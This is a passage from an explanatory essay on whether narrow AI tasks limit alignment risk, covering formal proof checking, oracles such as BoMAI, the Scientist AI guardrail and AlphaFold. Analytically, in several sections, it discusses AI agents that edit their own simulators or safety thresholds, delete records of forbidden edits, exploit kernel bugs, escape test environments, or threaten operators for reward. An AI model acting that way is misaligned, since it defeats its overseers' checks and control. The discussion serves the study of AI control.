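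Specifying what belongs in the group is harder. The true reward covers everything people care about, so a log that shows a steady 50 hertz is not acceptable if the agent achieved it by cutting off a hospital. The group has to be "steady frequency and nothing else wrong", which brings back Kosoy's objection to the strawberry task. An impact penalty might supply the "nothing else wrong" condition, but the theorems do not cover such penalties, because a penalty compares an outcome with what would have happened anyway, whereas their proxy scores each outcome by itself.

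Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use a different model to study how many mistakes an objective can contain before it becomes catastrophic. People and an AI each score every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The AI's scores are catastrophic if optimising them strongly enough always leads to the state that people like least. When people consider no state perfect, one mistake can be enough. For example, at a railway junction with two switches, people score the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An AI that agrees about the first three but scores the crash 1 will cause the crash.

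Some goals have many perfect end states. If people also give states at least three different scores, the AI's scores can be catastrophic only if they are wrong about every perfect state and at least one other. With 1,000 states, of which 400 are perfect, that takes 401 mistakes. This favours bounded tasks, because once a cauldron is full, a great many states of the world satisfy the task equally well. But scores count as catastrophic only if they lead to disaster however the AI breaks ties. If the AI wrongly gives a single crash a score of 1, tying it with the 400 perfect states, it may still choose the crash, much as a satisficer may accept a flooded workshop. Cross and colleagues also prove only that catastrophic scores exist, and do not estimate how likely training is to produce them.

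Designers might add everything else that matters to the grid's objective, such as spare capacity and equipment condition. An earlier model by other researchers had shown that leaving out one such quantity can be disastrous. The philosopher Sven Neth objected that the model didn't cover objectives that include every quantity but simplify how they combine. Cross and colleagues find that these can fail too. Their restaurant agent's objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but it may weigh them so badly that the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. A combination of quantities is efficient if none can improve without another getting worse, and how bad the result can get depends on the worst efficient combination. If every efficient combination is acceptable, wrong weights do little harm, and people can sometimes choose bounded tasks for which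 this is true.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

The March theorems apply only to objectives that evaluate outcomes. Suppose the designers instead reward the agent for leaving the software alone. This objective contains no information about what people want from the grid, but it is safe if leaving the software alone is safe. The designers could then allow a few kinds of repair that they understand, while still forbidding any edit to the safety thresholds or the simulator.

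A rule that forbids certain edits is hard to express as an objective about outcomes. If the objective rewards logs that show no forbidden edits, the agent can earn the reward by making the edits and deleting the record of them. A rule about actions avoids this problem, but somebody still has to decide which actions to permit, and the agent may find a harmful way to combine them.

Real systems also never optimise their objectives completely. Maier and colleagues say this is because the model cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, its training data are limited, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. The first theorem therefore doesn't apply to real systems, but that doesn't make them safe. Just as a system shown tanks only on sunny days might learn to detect brightness instead, a grid agent could learn a goal that differs from its written objective and pursue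 it competently. The March researchers do not determine when a trained system with fixed parameters will behave as if it were optimising outcomes.

### What the agent could ruin

The first theorem is a weak constraint unless *V̄* is far below the safety threshold. If the reference level were 0.45 instead of 0.01, *D* would fall from 2.3 bits to about 0.007. A thermostat that can only set a room to between 15 and 25 degrees can do little harm whatever its objective. People can therefore reduce the number of bits a task needs by limiting what the system can affect.

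In their November paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a lower reference level like *V̄* "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They had used such a level in an early version of their March work. They now propose a scale with two different ends. Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is what they can expect from a course of events that is unrelated to their preferences and has the simplest possible description. In the building game Minecraft, this might be a world in which every block is random, so nothing remains of the player's city. That world would be far worse than the baseline but better than one built by an agent trying to make the player miserable.

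For any η between 0 and 1, performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅,

where *V*⊥ is the orthogonal value and *V*∅ is the baseline value. In one of their small gridworlds the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the benefit. A robot that knocks over a vase would be only slightly below the baseline.

The November paper also qualifies the March claim that simple or random behaviour is safe. Pressing random buttons in Minecraft changes almost nothing, but Marklund and colleagues note that random actions could be very harmful in other environments. A grid's control software is probably one of them, since a random edit could cause a blackout. Leaving the software alone is a much safer starting point than changing it at random.

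Both March bounds also assume that the designers write the objective once, before the agent learns about its environment. The researchers concede that designers should do better if they keep updating it, by giving feedback, answering the agent's questions and letting it learn from its surroundings. In the lottery, designers who could wait for the draw would need to find a safe outcome for only one number, so the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. A task AI that consults its users before each step would gain much of this advantage if they could recognise a safe plan. The grid's operators could not recognise one if they relied on a simulator the agent had already edited.

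## Proving a theorem that a computer can check

The grid's operators needed a check that their agent could not tamper with. Mathematicians have something close to that in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Formal mathematics may therefore be the best candidate for a valuable task with almost no value footprint. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of two results that mathematicians had sought for generations.

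### How the check works

Lean keeps the statement of a theorem separate from its proof, so people can fix the goal long before anyone can reach it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, at a time when nobody had a proof. Checking a proof takes four steps:

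1. A person or an AI writes the proof in Lean, at any length.
2. Lean translates it into a long series of elementary logical steps.
3. A small program called the kernel compares each step with a fixed set of rules.
4. If every step obeys the rules, the theorem follows from Lean's standard axioms. If any step breaks them, the kernel rejects the proof.

The proof checker's kernel verifies the proof, so nobody has to judge it or trust its author. An AI given this goal scores 1 if the kernel accepts a proof of the chosen statement and 0 otherwise. It can pursue that goal without knowing anything about what people care about.

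Some doubt remains because the kernel may have a bug. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Careful users therefore check a proof with several kernels written by different programmers, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Each further check removes a little more doubt, like the broomstick's extra buckets, but people decide when to stop checking.

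### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

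The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the Mathlib statement, which experts had already vetted, and several kernels accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes a separate check in which one kernel went through the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors.

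Claude had also written one of the checkers, con-leche, under close human supervision. Anyone who suspects that an AI's checker would be too lenient with the AI's own work can rely on the checkers that other programmers wrote.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the problem. Alpöge says in his note that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof builds on an older method that uses polynomials that vanish to a high order at chosen points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so Claude suggested imitating one with a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts.

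The result therefore shows that an expert and an AI can together do what no expert had managed in 167 years, and that the AI can supply a decisive idea. It is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone. In an earlier attempt that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but produced a different new result.

### Fluids that blow up

OpenAI's agents worked with less mathematical guidance. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

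OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems, showed them this solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and verify the Lean version.

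If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century of continuous work, in less than four days. People chose the problem and managed the search, but their later prompts drew on the agents' results.

The agents may still have drawn on other people's ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, partly in OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours of a breakthrough. The company says neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely and says the proofs differ significantly.

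These results are strong evidence for the first two premises of the small-task reply. People could specify both tasks without a theory of human values, and success mattered, at least to science. Thousands of published results had assumed the Riemann hypothesis. The practical value of the Navier–Stokes proof is less clear. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, the proof does not affect the contexts where engineers and forecasters use the equations. Neither theorem would stop a careless AI project, so neither is pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense.

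### Does the statement say what people meant?

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people wanted. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. No sound kernel would accept a proof of this false statement. But a mistake could also make a statement easier to prove than the intended one, and the kernel would then accept a correct proof of it.

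The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained all the necessary definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully. In October, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 theorems. Buzzard found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

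Errors like these can mislead people badly, but mathematicians can find them without agreeing about what is good, so these errors add very little to the task's value footprint.

### What the agents do and use while searching

A proof is valid even if an agent stole computing time to find it. OpenAI's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they had more ways to affect the world than a program that only writes proofs. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them. Such safeguards matter because other agents have broken out of their test environments, and the kernel that checks the proof would not detect whether OpenAI's agents had done the same.

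Even the proof file can be dangerous, because Lean is a programming language and its files can run code on the user's computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine 13 million lines of AI-written Lean, he put the code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files. The communities that certified the Riemann proof ran their final checks on an export that contained the logical steps but no executable code.

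An agent might also look for a bug in the kernel instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude's work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this worry was one reason for building better checkers. He has not yet seen an agent look for such a bug without being told to.

Resources are a more basic problem. The goal of finding a proof is complete once the kernel accepts one, but until then more effort may always help, and if no proof exists the search never has to end. The search is therefore a task in Arbital's sense only if someone limits the effort. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. The actual proof needed nothing like that, but this does not refute Bostrom, because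 people controlled Claude's computing power and there is little reason to think that Claude cared about the proof above everything else.

*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes result in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2026 post with the same title as the OpenAI announcement it discusses, estimates that the agents' output on all the problems they attempted would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share is about $6.5 million. Whether a theorem is worth that much is a value judgment, but people can make it by setting a budget, and the AI doesn't need to know their reasons.

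### The effects on mathematicians

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems. They object that AI companies use these problems as a benchmark, whereas mathematicians treat solving a problem as a tool for understanding and a rough measure of it.

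*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives a detailed account of the declaration. The medallists say that companies have rushed out solutions without properly writing them up, explaining the new ideas or citing earlier work. They also worry about students, who learn to do research by struggling with problems themselves. They think that mass-producing answers of "true" or "false" could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

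The Riemann proof came ten weeks later and fits much of this description. When Alpöge released it, nobody could explain it in full. The kernel had checked whether the theorem was true, but mathematicians also wanted to know why. Designers could ask an AI for a proof that people would find illuminating, but they would then lose the mechanical check, because no program can decide whether a proof meets that standard.

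Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts. He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what AI produces, as they do with difficult human work. Some of this work has begun. By 25 November, a version of the Riemann proof was down to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of AI, but it relies on thirteen steps that it doesn't prove.

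Mathematicians may therefore come to understand the proofs later, but that would not settle the complaints about credit and students. These harms came from the companies' choices about which problems to attack and when to announce the answers, not from an AI misreading its instructions. So a task can have a tiny value footprint for the AI and still affect people a great deal.

### A narrow task is not a narrow system

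The kernel can only check proofs, but Claude and OpenAI's internal model are general systems, not dedicated theorem provers. OpenAI's agents read sources, ran code and exchanged 2.7 million messages to produce the Navier–Stokes proof. Their task was narrow, but they kept all their other skills, as a general agent ordered to copy a strawberry would.

A kernel therefore gives people control over the answer but not over the system that produced it, so they need other safeguards against whatever else the AI might do. Control over the answer is still valuable because people can safely believe a proof that passes every check even if they completely distrust the AI's motives, which is true of very few other things an AI might tell them.

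Companies also work on mathematics because they hope to make their systems more general. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, from Columbia News, describes extraordinary spending by the AI industry on the idea that mechanising proof is key to a more general ability to reason. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can test conclusively, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet suitable for weapons but suggests that the same process could enrich it further.

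Williams thinks this could be wrong, because the type of intelligence that proves theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. An AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. But an agent could do a lot of damage with programming skill alone, so people would still have to control it.

### Where mechanical checks end

Software is the field closest to mathematics, since programmers can write down what a program should do and prove that it does it. Con-leche, for example, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Its users still have to trust the software that turns its code into a running program, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another language, which is very unlikely to have the same fault.

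Most programs are harder to specify. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website written in Lean. Its author proved a few properties, but most of the work was ordinary engineering, and the standard for success was a set of official tests. A program can pass such tests without doing what its users want, as the grid agent did in its simulator. The grid's designers might be able to prove that the software never loosens a safety threshold, but not that it never harms anyone, because they have no formal definition of harm.

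In engineering, a computer can check that the calculated stress in a bridge stays below a limit or that a wing design produces enough lift. These checks apply to a model of the bridge or wing, and the real one may behave differently. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, and a singularity marks a point where they stop describing the real fluid, since no real fluid can move infinitely fast. Somebody also has to decide how much risk, noise and expense is acceptable. The strawberry task is even harder to check mechanically, because nobody can state "do nothing else" as a theorem about the real world.

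A reliable check also doesn't guarantee a small value footprint. If an AI found a fast way to factor very large numbers, anyone could confirm an answer by multiplying the factors together, but the method would break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. An attempt to break into a computer is also easy to check, since it either works or fails. Before people hand over such a task, they have to consider what would happen if the AI succeeded, which can't be determined with a proof checker.

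## Answering questions without acting on the world

Most useful answers can't be checked the way Lean's kernel checks a proof. Some researchers would still rely on what Bostrom calls an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and let people decide what to do with each answer. This may shrink the value footprint of the AI's task, or it may just shift the questions of value to whoever consults the AI and acts on its answers.

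### Oracles and tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", which is similar to an oracle. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. A powerful AI might likewise calculate the best way to achieve a goal and leave people to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that year that a plan for anything difficult would have more consequences than people could read through. The tool would have to choose which ones to report, and choosing well would require knowing what people care about.

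Suppose a company wants an oracle to design a new painkiller. The company has to ask factual questions rather than ask for a "safe" drug, because what counts as safe depends on value judgments. The oracle answers each question with a probability.

| Question | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it relieve severe pain in most patients? | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Does it make more than 1 patient in 100 dependent? | 0.30 | 0.02 |
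| Does it damage the livers of heavy drinkers? | not asked | not asked |

Answering the first two questions doesn't require knowing how bad pain or dependence is, so the oracle's value footprint is small. But the company still has to decide which drug to develop by weighing better pain relief against a higher risk of dependence. It also had to think of the questions, and it didn't ask about effects on the liver. An oracle that doesn't know what people care about has no reason to mention them.

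Most of the effects on the world therefore now come from the company's actions. This is still better than an AI making and distributing a painkiller by itself, because people can pause before acting on the answer to run trials and consult a regulator. Yudkowsky expects the users of a task AI to do the long-range forecasting themselves, but an oracle's users could also ask it what would probably happen over ten years if pharmacies sold drug A without a prescription.

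All this assumes that the oracle has no aims of its own. If it had any, it could pick answers for their effect on its readers. One open problem listed on Arbital is how to give an oracle a goal that creates no incentive to leave its box or "optimize its programmers".

### An agent with no use for the outside world

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe one possible solution, which they call boxed myopic artificial intelligence, or BoMAI. It is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns which actions bring it reward. A very capable agent of this type could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward itself and stopping anyone from interfering. BoMAI's designers try to remove that incentive:

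1. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. While the door is closed, no information can leave.
2. The AI can only print text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
3. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges. If the operator leaves early, the episode ends and brings no more reward.
4. The AI chooses whatever text it expects to earn the most reward in the current episode. Later episodes count for nothing.
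5. Its text can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the reward it can get.

BoMAI would therefore gain nothing by, say, persuading the operator to copy its code onto the internet.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses BoMAI's actions so that it can learn from them, though this happens less often as it runs out of things to learn. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided that the theories it starts with include the true one. They expect it to do much better. If the operator supplied enough relevant data, they think it could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if the mentor was not very good at studying cancer.

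It is harder to prove that BoMAI lacks ambition outside the room, because it plans with a learned model of the world that may be wrong about where its reward comes from. For example, a server outside might keep a copy of every reward. A model in which the server's copy is the one that counts could fit past episodes as well as the truth does, and an AI that used this model would have a reason to tamper with the server. The researchers call a model benign if it gives the AI no such reason to influence the outside world. They also make the AI favour models that need little memory, and then argue as follows:

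1. With enough experience, the AI's preferred model predicts its episodes accurately.
2. If the penalty for memory is severe enough, this model almost certainly ends up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
3. By assumption, any model that predicts accurately but is not benign needs more memory than that.
4. So from some point on, the AI's preferred model is almost certainly benign.

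The designers can bring the probability as close to 1 as they like by increasing the penalty. The argument depends mostly on the assumption in step 3, that a model has to represent more of the world if the reward depends on events outside the room. As evidence, the researchers looked at successful programs on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks and found that programs for larger environments used more memory. This is consistent with the assumption but far from a test of it, because none of those programs had to infer where its reward came from.

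The proof also covers only the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that, long before the AI understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans there, it should learn that an open door ends its rewards. Nobody could run BoMAI either, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".

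A sealed room would suit mathematics much better than the painkiller, because a proof checker inside the room could give the reward. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. The operator can't run a clinical trial without leaving the room, which ends the episode. So the operator has to reward a design that looks convincing, and the AI has an incentive to avoid only the mistakes the operator can recognise.

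Cohen and colleagues accept this, but they don't consider such deception dangerous in an AI with no outside ambitions. If a design failed, a better-informed team could go in to hear the next one, then ask for the best argument against it in another episode. They worry more that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since the AI can only act through the operator.

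That may be enough to prevent a takeover, but a faulty painkiller could still injure patients before anyone noticed. What happens to patients comes too late to affect BoMAI's reward, so it has no reason to harm or protect them. Protecting them is entirely up to the operator and whoever tests the drug.

### A scientist without goals

Michael Cohen later worked with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, on an AI design that doesn't use rewards for results in the world. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this design the Scientist AI. They argue that people are likely to lose control of an AI only if it has intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only give probabilities.

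Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A theory gets more weight if it predicts the data well and less if it is long. Each extra bit in its description halves its initial weight, so ten extra bits divide that weight by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to count against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because the agenda would take extra bits to describe.

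Suppose two theories of how drug A works fit the data. One has a weight of 0.7 and gives the drug a 90 per cent chance of relieving severe pain in most patients. The other has a weight of 0.3 and gives it a 20 per cent chance. The AI's answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If it used only the more likely theory, it would say 0.9 and be overconfident. It can also suggest an experiment that would help tell the theories apart, and people then carry it out.

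A language model learns to continue text as people would, and may pick up human motives as a result. The Scientist AI instead treats most text as evidence that somebody made a claim. If a company writes in a leaflet that a painkiller is not addictive, the AI records that the company wrote this and separately estimates whether it is true.

The AI also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a plan harder for it to pursue. Its forecasts could still influence events. For example, a forecast that a drug will fail might scare off investors and so make the drug fail. Users can avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

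### What LawZero has published

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, to build this type of AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists. Canada and Germany have since jointly promised up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

In the summer of 2026, LawZero and its collaborators published a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The argument covers only the Predictor, the part of the Scientist AI that estimates probabilities, though Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presents it as a case for an AI that watches other models and blocks their dangerous actions.

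Their main requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. If developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after release, it might learn to give answers that make the world easier to predict. It therefore learns from a fixed set of data, and developers must not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them.

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Such a Predictor would underestimate some harm often enough to get harmful answers past a safety check. The researchers prove that

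P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The possible Predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, which takes 100 misjudged replies per user. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 of them. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But one false assumption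 can cause thousands of errors. A Predictor that wrongly treated drug A as non-addictive would underestimate the danger to every patient, so *R* could be far larger than the illustration suggests.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly in practice. Their guarantee also depends on the available data. If the data contain no hint that the drug is addictive, even a perfect Predictor will fail to predict it. They list requirements for the process that separates claims from facts, but do not give a finished algorithm. The theorem therefore identifies what designers would have to establish about a Predictor, but it does not show that any existing system is safe.

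### Somebody has to define harm

The safety check, or guardrail, is an ordinary program that asks the Predictor how much an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. It measures the increase in log-odds:

increase = ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

where *p*₁ is the probability of the harm if the program releases the answer and *p*₀ is the probability if it does not. The program withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

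Suppose the designers define the harm as at least 1,000 deaths from misuse of the painkiller. The Predictor puts the probability at 0.2 per cent if the company gets the recipe and 0.1 per cent if it doesn't. The increase is about 0.69 on a natural-log scale, so the program withholds the recipe if the threshold is 0.5 and releases it if the threshold is 1.

People have to choose both the definition of harm and the threshold. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question of value and leave it open. They say that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They hope an imperfect definition will be enough here, because the Predictor is never trained to satisfy it. But needing a written definition brings part of the value footprint back into the system.

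In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues deal with vague words by having the guardrail consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and block any answer that is too likely to break the rule on at least one reading. This is sensible for a word like "poison", but it makes the system more hesitant. If there are five readings, and an answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking the rule on each, it has a 41 per cent chance of breaking the rule on at least one. This guardrail behaves much like a value-conservative AI, so the paralysis objection applies to it too. The 2026 argument also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. It may not be for patients in severe pain, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

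Small risks can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of the harm by 0.01 and the increases simply added up, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, even though no single answer came near the threshold. The designers would therefore also need to limit the total risk. *Safety from Honesty* suggests giving the system a risk budget to spread over its answers but leaves the details to later work.

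*AI Safety* (2026) applies the same check when an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and another program compares them with limits that people have set. The paper recommends adding independent controls so that safety does not depend on the Predictor alone.

### Can an AI find good answers without a goal?

One objection is that finding good answers looks like pursuing a goal. To find a new painkiller, for example, somebody must search through a vast number of molecules, choose experiments and abandon dead ends. If the Scientist AI can't do that, companies may prefer an agent that can.

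Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system may search, as long as the goal is written in a program people can read, not encoded in the Predictor's learned weights. The program could propose molecules, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to work, and keep the best. It could also query databases or run simulations.

This is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals, but the search can still go wrong. A program that keeps only the highest-scoring molecules will also keep those the Predictor has wrongly scored highly. Suppose the Predictor gives a top score to one useless molecule in a million. A search through 100 million molecules would find about 100 of these, and if only ten molecules worked, the useless ones would outnumber them ten to one. Laboratory tests would rule out most of the useless molecules, though a drug that worked but had a delayed side effect might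 get through. People can at least see how hard the program is searching and tell it to stop, as they could with a quantilizer that takes the best of a fixed number of samples.

Asking for plans is riskier than asking for molecules. The 2025 proposal acknowledges that if a user keeps asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carries out each answer and reports the results, the user has turned the Scientist AI into an agent. The 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built around the Predictor or deliberate misuse. A company that wanted repeat customers could ask which painkiller was most likely to make patients dependent, and an honest Predictor would answer accurately unless the guardrail's definition of harm included dependence.

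### Science without people

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has considered restricting what the AI knows as well as what it can do. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he describes "STEM AI", which developers would train only on problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This is meant to keep it from learning to model people, partly because an AI that models agents may be more likely to become one. Hubinger thinks it could still cure major illnesses and bring enormous economic benefits. But it could not help researchers align other AI systems with people, since that requires thinking about people. The technology it produced might also make dangerous AI easier to build. It could predict how tightly a painkiller binds to a receptor, but the company would have to find out for itself whether patients become dependent, since that also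 depends on how they behave.

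## Predicting protein structures with a single-purpose system

Hubinger's STEM AI could still work on almost any scientific problem, but AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, works on only one. It predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. It does this far better than any person could, yet nobody expects it to resist being switched off. If other hard tasks had systems like AlphaFold, the third premise of the small-task reply would be easy to satisfy, because each system would be unable to do anything outside its task.

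### What made the problem suitable

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working out that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The prediction task is easy to state, since the input is the protein's amino acid sequence and the output is the positions of its atoms in space. The right answer is a physical fact, so a system can find it without knowing what anyone values.

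Biologists had also spent decades solving structures in the laboratory and publishing them, which gave DeepMind a large set of correct answers for training. Related proteins in other species provided another clue, because two amino acids that tend to change together as proteins evolve probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold looks for such patterns in an alignment, a table that lists the sequences of related proteins side by side.

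Researchers can score a prediction exactly. A common measure, the TM-score, lays the predicted chain over the measured one and computes

TM = (1/L) × Σ 1/(1 + (dᵢ/d₀)²),

where *L* is the number of amino acids, *d*ᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of amino acid *i*, and *d*₀ is a length that grows with the size of the protein. For a protein of 150 amino acids, *d*₀ is about 4.6 ångströms, or 4.6 ten-millionths of a millimetre. An amino acid in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, one that is 4.6 ångströms off adds 0.5, and one that is 20 ångströms off adds only 0.05. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a score above 0.5 usually means that the overall fold is right.

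AlphaFold made its name in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test that takes place every two years. According to its organisers, CASP (2026), it works like this:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers which structures they expect to publish soon.
2. The organisers release the sequences but not the structures.
3. Research groups submit their predictions.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

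A structure predictor has no access to the experiments that produce the answers, unlike the grid agent, which could edit the simulator that tested its code. In Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, computational biologist and CASP co-founder John Moult says DeepMind chose a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

### Accuracy, coverage and limits

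AlphaFold's second version dominated CASP in 2020, and Moult said at the time that it had "largely solved" structure prediction. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, for each individual domain (a compact unit of a protein) in the 2024 round, at least one group predicted the fold correctly. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in predicting the path of a single protein's backbone.

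Coverage is also very wide. The AlphaFold Database holds 241,070,489 predicted structures (EMBL-EBI, *AlphaFold Database release notes*), and more than three million people have used it, according to EMBL, the European laboratory that helps run it. In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in San Francisco, released ESMFold2, a newer program that it says leads standard tests of how proteins fit together. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that Biohub used it to predict 1.1 billion structures, and quotes a biologist who wonders how well the program handles proteins unlike any already known.

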